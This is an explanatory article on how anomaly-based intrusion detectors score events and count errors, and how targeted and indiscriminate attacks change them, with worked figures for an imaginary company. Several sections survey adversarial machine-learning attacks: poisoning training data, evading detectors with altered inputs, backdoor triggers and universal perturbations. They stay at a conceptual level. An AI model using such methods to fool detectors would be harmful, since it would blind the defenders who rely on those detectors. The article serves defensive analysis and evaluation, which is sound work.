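# Targeted and indiscriminate misclassification attacks, and their different effects on anomaly detection

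## How does an anomaly detector work, and how can it be wrong?

An anomaly detector scores events by how far they depart from normal behaviour and flags those that score above a threshold. Banks use anomaly detectors on card payments, and factories use them on sensor readings. One of the oldest uses, which researchers were already working on in the 1980s, is intrusion detection, the search for hostile activity on a computer or network. The events there might be logins, system log entries or connections between two machines.

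An attacker can try to make a detector misclassify a few chosen events (a targeted attack) or events in general (an indiscriminate attack). The two attacks do very different damage, mostly because nearly every event on a network is benign. This imbalance affects the detector's errors even when nobody is attacking it.

An anomaly-based system models normal behaviour and then looks for departures from it, while the main alternative, a signature-based system, matches activity against predefined patterns of known attacks (survey: *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2026). Anomaly detection can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But unusual activity is often innocent (a new backup job, an employee travelling abroad), and false positives tend to rise when benign behaviour changes over time.

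### From scores to alerts

Training usually needs no examples of attacks. *IDSForge* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, represents each flow of traffic as a list of numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and trains the detector only on benign flows. The detector then gives each new flow a single score for how unusual it is. One common method trains a neural network to compress normal flows and rebuild them. The network rebuilds unfamiliar flows less accurately than familiar ones, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score. Another method estimates how densely normal flows are clustered around the new one, and gives a high score to a flow with few normal flows nearby.

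Someone must choose a threshold before a score can become an alert, meaning a flagged event that goes to a person or an automated system for action. Some rules for choosing the threshold use only the scores of normal events. *LIGHT-HIDS* (2025), a detector that watches individual computers, runs attack-free data through the finished system and sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean score. This rule assumes that the scores of normal data roughly follow a bell curve. Even if they follow it exactly, about 2.3% of normal events score above the threshold, so a network with a million normal events a day would get about 23,000 false alarms. Flagging only one normal event in a thousand would require a threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

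Setting the threshold at a percentile of benign scores avoids the assumption about the curve. *X-SPUR* (2026), a detector for Ethernet networks in vehicles, does this. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile flags one benign event in a thousand, provided that future benign traffic resembles the sample. The developers tried settings from the 90th to the 99.99th percentile and reported results at the 99.94th, where about 98% of the traffic windows flagged were real attacks and the detector caught about 98% of the attack windows. They chose that setting because it did best on the test data, but an operator cannot choose this way without already knowing which events are attacks. They recommend that in practice an expert choose the setting according to how many false alarms the deployment can tolerate.

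The threshold can also vary by chance. Two detectors, Argus and Euler, set their thresholds using a random sample of training events, and *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that the threshold could vary enough between runs to change detection substantially. Two runs may therefore raise different alerts even if they rank events in much the same order.

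### Counting the errors

A false alarm, or false positive, is a benign event that the detector flags. A miss, or false negative, is a malicious event that it does not flag. Four ratios describe how often these errors happen, and most of the confusion about detectors comes from mixing up what each one divides by:

- The false-positive rate is the share of benign events that the detector flags.
- The detection rate (also "recall" or "true-positive rate") is the share of malicious events that it flags.
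- The base rate is the share of all events that are malicious.
- Precision is the share of alerts that concern malicious events.

Take an imaginary company whose network produces 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them malicious. The base rate is then 0.01%. Its detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90%, which gives these daily counts, rounded:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All events |
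|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 alerts concern real attacks, so precision is about 8%. The company's analysts can examine 1,200 alerts a day, so they get through them all, but they look at roughly eleven false alarms for every attack they find.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. This detector classifies 99.9% of events correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly while catching no attacks.

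Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. *APHRODITE* (Bolzoni and Etalle, 2006) notes that a low threshold yields many alarms and few misses, that a high one does the opposite, and that trained staff usually look for the compromise by hand. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the opposite corner, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the straight diagonal between them, so a useful detector's curve has to lie above that diagonal.

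The curve shows a detector's possible performance, but the operator has to run the detector at one point on it. Ahsan and Liu (2026) call this the operation point in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, and the security team chooses it at deployment. A false-positive rate means little without the detection rate at the same point. As *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) notes, a lower false-positive rate may come with better detection or with more missed attacks.

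The imaginary company can use only a small part of the curve, at the far left of the plot. If its analysts are to examine every alert, and 90 alerts are genuine, the false-positive rate cannot go above about 0.11%. Two detectors may have similar curves overall but differ greatly in that region, which is a reason to distrust summary scores that average over all thresholds.

### Why most alerts are false

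A detector with a precision of 8% is not necessarily a poor one. Axelsson made the classic argument for this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because among 10,000 people the test will probably find the one who is sick but will also give a positive result to about 100 of the healthy. People tend to overlook the rarity of the disease when they judge the result, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

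The same reasoning, which is Bayes' theorem, gives the precision of any detector:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When attacks are rare, precision depends heavily on the false-positive rate, because that rate applies to nearly all records while the detection rate applies to only a few. Axelsson calculated the effect for a small installation with a couple of dozen users. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions of ten records each, so 20 records in a million were malicious. Even with perfect detection, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. With a detection rate of 70%, which he thought more realistic, precision falls to 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even with perfect detection.

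The detection rate affects precision much less than the false-positive rate does. In the company above, a detector that caught all 100 malicious events would raise precision from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth, without improving detection, would raise it to 47%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms. He compared his requirement with published test results, and the only report on anomaly detection that he judged suitable showed false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

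He also calculated the chance that an unflagged event is benign, which is close to 100% whatever the detection rate. The company's detector leaves 10 malicious events among almost 999,000 unflagged ones. If it caught nothing, unflagged events would still be benign about 99.99% of the time, so this figure can be very high even when the detector is failing.

Axelsson's inputs were assumptions, and he called the probabilities subjective. The answer also depends on what counts as one event. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account may leave traces in hundreds of records, which gives the detector hundreds of chances to detect the intrusion. Axelsson conceded that his scenario fits such cases less well. The company's 100 malicious events might also come from only a few intrusions, so the detector could miss 10 events and still catch every intruder. This weakens the argument about misses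 more than the one about false alarms, because benign events still vastly outnumber malicious ones.

More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the fallacy persisted, partly because the field did not clearly understand what a low false-alarm rate entails. Recent measurements support his view. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) reports tree-based classifiers with a weighted F1 score of about 0.97 on DS2OS, a data set in which attacks are rare. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and the weighted version averages over the classes by size, so the benign class dominates it. But the precision on attacks was 0.43, so about 57% of the flags were false alarms. On a data set with nearly equal numbers of attacks and benign events, the weighted score and the score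 for attacks alone were almost the same.

Test data often hide the problem because they contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) describes a neural network that looks for denial-of-service traffic, which is meant to overwhelm a service with requests. In one test set, about a third of the traffic windows were attacks. The network flagged 0.56% of the benign windows and missed 0.19% of the attacks, so about 99% of its flags were correct. With the same two rates and the company's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a precision below 2%.

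A detector's false-positive rate also varies with the type of traffic. Bolzoni and Etalle tested POSEIDON, an anomaly-based network detector, on a standard set of simulated traffic from 1999. For web traffic, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged 0.0018% of packets. For Telnet, an old protocol for remote logins, it caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.72%. Critics have faulted that data set, so the exact values deserve some caution, but the gap is very large. The company's 0.1% is an average, so its rates for different types of traffic could also differ widely.

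### Who receives the alerts

In a large organisation, alerts usually go to a security operations centre, the team that monitors systems and responds to threats. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes three tiers of staff: the first does the initial sorting, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for threats that no tool has reported. This sorting is called alert triage, which *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) defines as deciding whether an alert is justified or a false positive. Analysts see alerts from intrusion detectors alongside those from software on individual computers and from rules that search the central logs.

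Many centres also use software that responds to alerts by running predefined "playbooks", as *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes. A playbook might cut a computer off from the network when a certain kind of alert arrives. The same alert can both trigger a playbook and go into an analyst's queue.

The number of alerts a centre can handle varies too much for any one figure to be typical. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, cites reports of a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, and one estimate that the median organisation gets about 100. *SherAgent* (2026) describes one centre that receives thousands of raw alerts a day. Filtering leaves hundreds of high-priority alerts for manual work, and each high-severity alert takes an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. At that pace, 1,200 alerts would take 200 to 400 hours, or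 25 to 50 eight-hour shifts. The imaginary company must therefore have a very large team or, more plausibly, one that dismisses most alerts after a minute or two and investigates only a few at length.

### Where an attacker can interfere

An attacker can interfere with a detector while it learns or when it scores inputs. Poisoning alters the training data so that the detector learns a wrong model of normal behaviour or a wrong threshold. Axelsson already listed this among the weaknesses of anomaly detection, since an attacker might teach the system that his activities are normal. A test-time attack instead manipulates the inputs to a trained detector, for example by changing hostile traffic until its score falls below the threshold. Older papers call the first kind causative and the second exploratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from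 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also distinguishes attacks during training from attacks during deployment. It adds that anomaly detection needs very low rates of both misses and false alarms, and that trying to achieve both makes the models susceptible to attack. An attacker can use either kind of attack against a detector that keeps learning from live traffic, but can only manipulate the inputs if the training data and model are out of his reach.

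## What makes an attack targeted or indiscriminate?

The distinction comes from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, who used an intrusion detector as their running example. They described any attack on a learning system by three properties:

- Influence separates poisoning from test-time attacks.
- Security violation is the kind of harm. An integrity violation lets hostile inputs through, and an availability violation causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
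- Specificity is how particular the attacker is about which inputs the system gets wrong. At the targeted end he cares about one input or a small set of them. At the indiscriminate end his goal is much looser, for example "any false negative".

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues called specificity a continuous spectrum from the start. Their 2010 paper, *The security of machine learning*, kept the three properties and explained specificity through costs. In this account, each wrong verdict has a cost for the defender and a roughly equal benefit for the attacker. In a targeted attack the high costs fall on a few inputs, and in an indiscriminate one they spread over a broad range. The security violation determines whether misses or false alarms carry the high costs. The three properties vary independently, so they give eight kinds of attack.

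A year later, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) again described specificity as a spectrum but, for simplicity, sorted attacks into two groups, targeted and indiscriminate. It also added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses a system's responses to infer confidential information. A privacy attack can succeed without causing a wrong verdict, so the distinction based on which verdicts are wrong doesn't apply to it.

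The meaning of "availability" varies more across these papers. In the 2006 and 2011 papers, it covers large numbers of both misses and false alarms. The 2010 paper ties it mainly to false alarms, because a filter that rejects benign inputs denies service to legitimate users. An "availability attack" in the older literature may therefore mean one that causes both kinds of error or one that mainly causes false alarms.

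### The target set

A simple formula makes the distinction more exact. Let T be the set of inputs that the attacker wants the detector to misjudge, f(x) the detector's verdict on an input x, and y the correct verdict. The attacker then tries to maximise

gain = the number of inputs x in T for which f(x) ≠ y

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier f to make errors on a set of inputs T. In a poisoning attack, the attacker causes these errors by changing f, and in a test-time attack, by changing the input x and leaving f alone. The attack is targeted if T is small, and it becomes more indiscriminate as T grows towards the whole range of inputs. This is a special case of the cost model that Barreno and colleagues used in 2010, with a cost of one for each error inside T and zero for everything else.

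It makes more sense to judge whether T is small by comparing it with the class of inputs under attack than with all traffic. At the imaginary company, that class is the day's 100 malicious events for misses and the 999,900 benign events for false alarms. An attacker who wants to hide one login has a T of one event. An attacker who wants to hide all 100 malicious events is as indiscriminate about misses as possible, but his T is only a ten-thousandth of the traffic.

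Some real attacks fall in the middle of the spectrum. Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker goes after every input that shares certain features. At the company, that could be every login from one branch office. The attacker needs an amount of poisoned data proportional to the subpopulation's size. They discuss this under targeted poisoning, although T might contain thousands of inputs.

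The formula also leaves out what happens to inputs outside T. An attacker who poisons the training data to get one input misjudged may shift the boundary between "normal" and "anomalous" too far and change the verdicts on its neighbours as well. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, call this collateral damage. They give the targeted attacker a second goal, which is to keep it low, and measure it with a ratio:

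performance drop ratio = performance of the poisoned classifier ÷ performance of the clean classifier

A value near 1 means that the classifier works about as well as before, except on the chosen input. A lower value means broader damage, which may make the defender suspicious, and if people stop trusting the classifier, the attacker gains less from fooling it. A clumsy targeted attack that does broad damage still counts as targeted, because Barreno and colleagues define specificity by the attacker's intention, but a defender who sees only the damage could easily mistake it for an indiscriminate attack.

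### The other meaning of "targeted"

Many papers instead use "targeted" for an attack that aims for one particular wrong answer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, separates the two meanings. It uses "attack specificity" for which inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and "error specificity" for which wrong class the attacker wants them to receive. An error-specific attacker wants one particular class, while an error-generic attacker accepts any class except the true one.

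One of their examples is the vision system of a humanoid robot called iCub, which had learned to recognise 28 kinds of object. By altering the image, they got it to classify a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup. The classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so the attacker searches for a small change to the image that maximises one of these quantities:

error-generic gain = highest score of any wrong class − score of the true class

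error-specific gain = score of the chosen class − highest score of any other class

The attack succeeds once the gain is above zero. Suppose the unaltered image scores 0.6 for detergent, 0.3 for hair spray and 0.1 for cup. An error-generic attacker starts with a gain of −0.3 and will probably push the image towards hair spray, the nearest wrong class. An attacker who wants the image classified as a cup starts with a gain of −0.5 and generally has to change the image more.

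With only two classes, both formulas reduce to the score of the wrong class minus the score of the true class. An anomaly detector either flags an event or doesn't, so each event can be misclassified in only one way. Once the attacker has chosen the inputs, error specificity gives him no further choice. Suciu and colleagues make the same point about their own attack, which in a two-class system means causing a false positive or a false negative.

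Real products sometimes have more than two outputs. SpamBayes, the spam filter that Barreno's group attacked, can also label a message "unsure". Barreno and colleagues still limited their 2010 analysis to two classes, partly because most systems make only one distinction that matters, such as whether the user will ever see the message. Error specificity would matter again for a detector that grades its alerts. An intruder might accept a "low severity" alert that nobody opens, while someone trying to waste the analysts' time would want a "high severity" one.

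Biggio and Roli's formula for poisoning attacks separates attack specificity from error specificity. The attacker chooses a set of clean inputs, which determines the attack specificity, and searches for poisoned training data that will make the retrained classifier do badly on them. Error specificity depends on the labels he uses to calculate the classifier's loss, a numerical measure of error. To cause errors of any kind, he maximises the loss against the correct labels. To cause particular errors, he minimises the loss against the labels he wants the classifier to assign.

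In a footnote, they object to an earlier paper's use of "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for specific and generic errors at test time, because readers could confuse this with the older meaning. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, which is meant to standardise the vocabulary, still uses "targeted" in both senses. It calls a test-time attack "targeted" if the attacker chooses which wrong class the model predicts and "untargeted" if any wrong class will do, but it defines a targeted poisoning attack as one that changes the prediction on a small number of chosen samples. An "untargeted" test-time attack may be directed at a single photograph, which would make it targeted in the sense that Barreno's group introduced.

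In what follows, "targeted" and "indiscriminate" refer only to the choice of inputs.

### Misses and false alarms

Either kind of attack can produce either kind of error. All four combinations below come from published work on attacks that poison the training data:

| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen inputs** | A traffic detector overlooks one planned denial-of-service attack | A worm filter blocks legitimate requests to one online resource |
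| **Broad class of inputs** | A virus detector lets later copies of a virus through | A spam filter rejects much of its owner's legitimate mail |

Only the traffic detector detects anomalies. The others learn to recognize hostile inputs, but they also have two possible outputs, so the same classification of attacks applies.

The worm filter, Autograph, looked for machines that behaved as if infected, in particular by scanning the network, and derived blocking rules from the traffic they sent. As Huang and colleagues recount, Chung and Mok showed that an attacker's machine could act infected and then send packets resembling legitimate requests to a chosen resource. Autograph would then learn to block the legitimate requests. This attack is targeted because the attacker wants to block requests to only one resource, and it works entirely through false alarms.

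An attack on the virus detector Polygraph shows the opposite combination. Newsome and colleagues put irrelevant features into all the malicious samples that the detector would learn from. According to a 2010 survey by Barreno and colleagues, Polygraph then treated those features as a necessary part of the virus, so it missed later copies that left them out. The attack is indiscriminate because it does not depend on getting one particular copy through, and it causes no false alarms.

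People understandably conflate the two distinctions. An intruder typically has one operation to hide, so a targeted miss is the natural example, while someone who wants a system switched off needs many errors, which in practice are mostly false alarms. The vocabulary of Vassilev and colleagues also encourages this, because their classification does not treat specificity as a separate property. Availability poisoning degrades a model indiscriminately on all samples, and targeted poisoning is an integrity violation that affects a few. The attack on Autograph would therefore count as an integrity violation in their scheme, since it produces the predictions the attacker wants on chosen inputs, but Barreno's and Huang's groups both call it an availability attack.

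### Cases that strain the definitions

An attacker may be content with any miss. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who has many variants of the same advertisement and needs only one to get past the filter. They call this attack indiscriminate because he doesn't mind which variant succeeds. His T is broad, but the filter may miss only one variant. The formula above fits him badly because it counts errors across T, while he gains almost everything from the first one.

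An indiscriminate attacker has a much easier task than one who must hide a particular event. Suppose a detector misses 10% of malicious events and an intruder tries 22 variants of an intrusion. If each variant's chance of escaping detection is independent of the others, the chance that at least one escapes is about 90%. The true figure would probably be lower, because similar variants tend to get similar scores. The detector would also flag about 20 of the 22, and Barreno and colleagues warn that the number of attempts can reveal the attacker. A targeted attacker may make only one attempt and so avoid this risk.

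A universal perturbation is a single small change that causes errors on most of the inputs to which it is added. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one for images by adjusting a pattern until it worked on most of a sample of pictures. The same pattern also worked on neural networks with other designs. Vassilev and colleagues also mention a universal attack on a commercial malware detector made by Cylance. An attack that uses a universal perturbation isn't necessarily indiscriminate, because the classifier errs only on inputs that carry the perturbation, and T contains only the inputs that the attacker wants misjudged. An attacker who adds it to one malicious file has carried out a targeted attack, whereas T is broad if he adds it to every malicious file he sends.

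Backdoors raise a similar problem. In the first backdoor poisoning attack, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker adds a small patch, called the trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class of his choice. The classifier learns to assign that class to any image with the trigger and behaves normally on the rest. T consists of every input that contains the trigger.

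This T contains an enormous number of possible inputs, because almost any image could carry the patch, but such inputs very rarely turn up in ordinary use. Frequency is the useful measure for a detector, since its error rates depend on the events it actually receives. Vassilev and colleagues note that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or the model's performance would suffer and users would become suspicious. They therefore group backdoors with targeted poisoning, as attacks on a small set of samples. If the trigger were common in benign traffic and the attacker chose "anomalous" as the verdict, the same technique would cause false alarms across the network and the attack would be indiscriminate.

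An attacker may also direct false alarms at one customer. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues listed attacks that make a system unusable for one person or service, and in 2010 they gave the example of a dishonest merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's sales traffic as intrusions. Suppose that a customer accounts for 50 of the imaginary company's daily events and an attacker gets all of them flagged. The customer's false-positive rate rises to 100%, while the company's overall rate rises only from 0.1% to about 0.105%. For the operator, this is a targeted attack that barely changes the averages. But a targeted attack can still overload the analysts if the customer is busy enough. With a customer ten times as large, there would be nearly 1,600 alerts a day in total, more than the 1,200 that the analysts can examine.

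Whether an attack is targeted depends on what counts as a single target, such as a message or an inbox. Barreno and colleagues discuss a spammer who forges a victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, so that bounce messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. They see no sense in asking which messages this attack targets, because it affects the whole inbox. They call it targeted if the spammer wants to hit one particular person's inbox, and indiscriminate if any of several would do, for example anyone's at a certain organisation. Someone classifying an attack on a detector must likewise choose whether to count events, users, machines or services as targets.

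### Whose inputs does the detector misjudge?

The last case depends on who owns the misjudged inputs. Suciu and colleagues distinguish three parties: the owner of the classifier, the owner of the input the attacker wants misjudged, and the attacker. The last two can be the same person. The author of a malicious program owns it and can keep rewriting it until it evades a detector. But an attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app cannot rewrite the app. He therefore can't use a test-time attack that alters the input, and has to poison the training data to move the classifier's boundary past the app.

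An attacker might send a detector harmless but odd-looking events of his own, hoping that it will flag them. He is indiscriminate in that he doesn't care which ones it flags, but his T is limited to events he made himself. Because f stays the same, the detector classifies everyone else's events as it would have without the attack.

The usual error rates don't show whether an attack is targeted or indiscriminate. If an attacker adds 1,000 harmless events to a company's daily traffic and the detector flags them all, false alarms double to 2,000 and the measured false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. A poisoning attack that doubled the rate for everybody would produce almost the same figures, but its extra alarms would concern real employees and customers, and any automatic response would affect them. When the extra alarms all concern the attacker's own events, other people suffer only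 indirectly, because analysts have less time for other work.

This separation does not always hold. If the detector retrains on recent traffic, the attacker's odd events may enter the training data and poison it, whether or not he intends this. He can also make his events look like someone else's. Barreno and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that blocks any machine from which an intrusion seems to come. An attacker sends it intrusions with a legitimate machine's address as the apparent source, and the system blocks that machine. The system correctly classifies each packet as hostile but attributes it to the wrong machine, so a count of false alarms would not include this attack.

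Harmless events that an attacker sends with hostile intent are awkward to classify. They contain no intrusion, so an analyst who investigates one will close it as a false positive. If an operator labelled them malicious, the alerts would count as correct detections, and the detector's precision would appear to improve while its analysts fell behind. It makes more sense to classify the events by their effect on the system, so that they count as benign and the alerts count as false alarms.

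## How does each kind of attack change the error rates?

On an average day, the imaginary company's detector examines 1,000,000 events, 100 of them malicious. When the detector is not under attack, it raises 1,090 alerts, 1,000 of them false, and misses 10 malicious events. The calculations below illustrate how attacks on the detector could change these numbers. They are not measurements, and they assume that events are independent and that the base rate stays the same.

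### Three attacks on the same detector

Suppose an intruder hides one login that the detector had a 90% chance of flagging. Expected alerts fall by 0.9, from 1,090 to 1,089.1, and expected misses rise by the same amount, from 10 to 10.9.

Nobody could see this change in the daily totals. If events are independent, the daily number of alerts has a standard deviation of about 32, which is about 35 times the size of the change. Even if the intruder hid one event every day, the company would have to average about 5,000 days of alerts, nearly 14 years, before the drop reached two standard errors.

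Now suppose an attacker forces wrong verdicts on a random 1% of all events. These 10,000 events include, on average, 9,999 benign events and one malicious event. The detector would have flagged about 10 of the benign events anyway, so the attack adds about 9,990 false alarms. It would have missed the malicious event 10% of the time, so the attack adds an average of 0.9 misses. The company now gets about 11,080 alerts a day, roughly nine times as many as its analysts can examine, and precision falls from 8% to 0.8%.

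At the limit, the attacker makes the detector wrong about everything, which produces 999,900 false alarms and 100 misses.

| | False alarms | Misses | Alerts | Detection rate | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,000 | 10 | 1,090 | 90% | 8.3% | 99.90% | 0.151 |
| One chosen event hidden | 1,000 | 10.9 | 1,089.1 | 89.1% | 8.2% | 99.90% | 0.150 |
| Random 1% of events wrong | 10,990 | 10.9 | 11,079 | 89.1% | 0.8% | 98.90% | 0.016 |
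| Every event wrong | 999,900 | 100 | 999,900 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Hiding one login and forcing errors on a random 1% of events each raise the expected number of misses by 0.9. But an intruder who hides his login knows it will get through, while the random attack has only a 1% chance of affecting any given event.

### The ratio of false alarms to misses

The random attack produces mostly false alarms even though the attacker has no preference for them. If he forces errors on a share q of all events, regardless of whether they are malicious, then on average:

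extra false alarms = q × benign events × (1 − false-positive rate)

extra misses = q × malicious events × detection rate

Dividing one by the other gives the general rule:

extra false alarms ÷ extra misses = (benign events ÷ malicious events) × (1 − false-positive rate) ÷ detection rate

At the company, this is 9,999 × 1.11, or about 11,100 false alarms for each miss. The factor of 1.11 is there because the attack can't cause an error on an event the detector already misclassifies. For a detector that makes few errors, the factor is close to 1, so the ratio of false alarms to misses is roughly the ratio of benign to malicious events.

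The rule also means that balanced test data are misleading about an indiscriminate attack. If half of the million events were malicious, errors on a random 1% would add 4,995 false alarms and 4,500 misses, so the attack would seem to cause both in roughly equal numbers.

Real attacks may work much better on one class than on the other. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) slightly altered the contents of recorded messages to test detectors for the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units. The detectors learned from labelled attacks, so they are not anomaly detectors, but they can make the same two errors. In one test of a decision tree, 95% of the altered malicious messages escaped detection, while only 1.4% of the altered benign ones raised false alarms. Misses outnumbered false alarms by 14,433 to 4,497, even though the recording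 had about 32 benign messages for every malicious one.

At the company, the same two error rates would produce about 14,000 false alarms and 95 misses. Misses would outnumber false alarms there only if the error rate on malicious events were more than about 10,000 times the rate on benign events. When attacks are this rare, the rule therefore holds even if the error rate is much higher on malicious events than on benign ones, but it does not apply to an attacker who leaves benign events alone.

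### How the operating point moves

On the ROC plot, misses push the detector's operating point down and false alarms push it to the right. Ahsan and Liu call this "operation point drift", and write that earlier research had reported only the downward kind. But Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, had already modelled both directions. In their model, attackers hide a share β of malicious events and turn a share α of benign events into false alarms:

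new detection rate = old detection rate × (1 − β)

new false-positive rate = α + old false-positive rate × (1 − α)

In the second formula, the detector always flags a share α of the benign events and flags the rest at the old rate. All three attacks on the company fit this model. Hiding one of the 100 malicious events sets β to 0.01 and α to 0, the random attack sets both to 0.01, and total misclassification sets both to 1.

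The random attack moves the company's operating point about one percentage point to the right and 0.9 of a percentage point down. These shifts look almost equal on the plot, but the first represents 9,990 errors and the second only 0.9 of an error.

Cárdenas and colleagues also show that, at a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate, so all points with the same precision lie on a straight line through the bottom-left corner of the plot. An attacker could halve the company's precision by doubling its false-positive rate, which takes about 1,000 more false alarms, or by hiding 45 of the 90 malicious events that the detector normally catches.

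These attacks raise the false positive rate, the false negative rate, or both, without lowering either, whereas changing the detection threshold lowers one rate but raises the other.

The attack's success rate alone does not determine how far the point moves. Ahsan and Liu got detectors to flag between 80% and 100% of the harmless packets they crafted, but these percentages cover only the attacker's packets. Even if the company's detector flagged 1,000 such packets a day, its measured false-positive rate would only double, to 0.2%.

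A detector's error rates can also change when nobody is attacking the detector itself. Cárdenas and colleagues built a simple detector that flagged programs run with unusually long inputs, and tested it on simulated data from 1998. On two weeks of data, it caught 10 of 13 attacks at one threshold with no false alarms. In three other weeks, ordinary programs also ran with long inputs and caused false alarms, and the detector missed a larger share of the attacks. A rise in false alarms combined with a fall in the detection rate is therefore weak evidence of an attack on the detector.

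### Why a detector that is always wrong is not the worst case

A detector that is wrong about every event has the highest possible error rates, but anyone who knows it is always wrong can reverse its outputs and get a perfect detector. On the ROC plot, this reversal moves the detector from the bottom-right corner to the top-left.

A detector is uninformative when its verdict does not depend on whether the event is malicious. Its detection rate then equals its false-positive rate, which puts it on the ROC diagonal. At the company, an alert from such a detector has a 0.01% chance of being genuine, the same as the chance that a randomly picked event is malicious. Reversing the verdicts doesn't make the detector informative.

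Cárdenas and colleagues discuss a measure from information theory that makes this precise:

intrusion detection capability = mutual information between truth and verdict ÷ entropy of the truth

The entropy is the uncertainty about whether an event is malicious before anyone sees the verdict, and the mutual information is how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Capability is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a detector that is always right or always wrong. The company's detector has a capability of about 0.57, and the random 1% attack lowers it to 0.36.

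An attacker who forces errors on a random share of the company's events destroys all the information in the verdicts when that share reaches about 47%, because the detection rate then equals the false-positive rate. If he forces errors on a larger share, the company can get information by reversing the verdicts.

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) proved a similar result in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* for a network of sensors that send yes-or-no reports to a central computer. An attacker controls some of the sensors and can flip their reports. If he flips all of them, he needs half of the sensors to make the reports useless. An attacker with 80% of the sensors does best by flipping each report with a probability of 62.5%, which flips half of all reports on average. The result assumes that the sensors' observations are independent given the truth, and that the central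 computer knows what fraction of the sensors the attacker controls. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that if he controls less than half, the computer can still decide reliably given enough sensors.

The company's analysts would probably discover an inverted detector quickly, because every alert they opened would be false. If they checked the 100 unflagged events, they would find that all of them were malicious. Before the analysts checked, though, automatic playbooks might have acted on hundreds of thousands of false alarms. And if the company reversed the detector's verdicts, the attacker could stop the attack, which would make nearly all the reversed verdicts wrong.

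Uninformative detectors can also do very different kinds of damage. One that flags nothing misses all 100 malicious events but leaves the analysts free for other work, while one that flags everything catches all 100 but overwhelms the analysts with 999,900 false alarms. Both lie on the diagonal and have a capability of 0.

### What summary measures leave out

Accuracy is almost useless for detecting a targeted attack. Hiding one event lowers the company's accuracy from 99.8990% to 99.8989% and its F1 from 0.151 to 0.150. Hiding all 100 events would lower accuracy only to 99.89%.

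The detection rate falls by 0.9 of a percentage point, but nobody has counted the missed attacks, so the company has to estimate the rate from tests. Cárdenas and colleagues warn that tests of intrusion detectors contain too few attacks for a confident estimate. Their own test had 13 attacks among 81,108 program runs, so one more miss would have lowered the measured detection rate by nearly eight points. Even a test with 100 independent attacks would have a standard error of three points. If the intruder altered only his own login, repeating the test would give the same result as before, because the detector has not changed.

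An average over all malicious events gives each the same weight, even though the attacker may care about hiding only one of them. In *Evaluation of Classifiers*, Cárdenas and Baras (2006) distinguish attackers who want to make the operator's chosen measure as bad as possible from those who only want to avoid detection. For example, an intruder hiding one login has no reason to care about the company's F1 score. Cárdenas and Baras recommend judging a detector by its performance under the worst feasible attack instead of its average performance.

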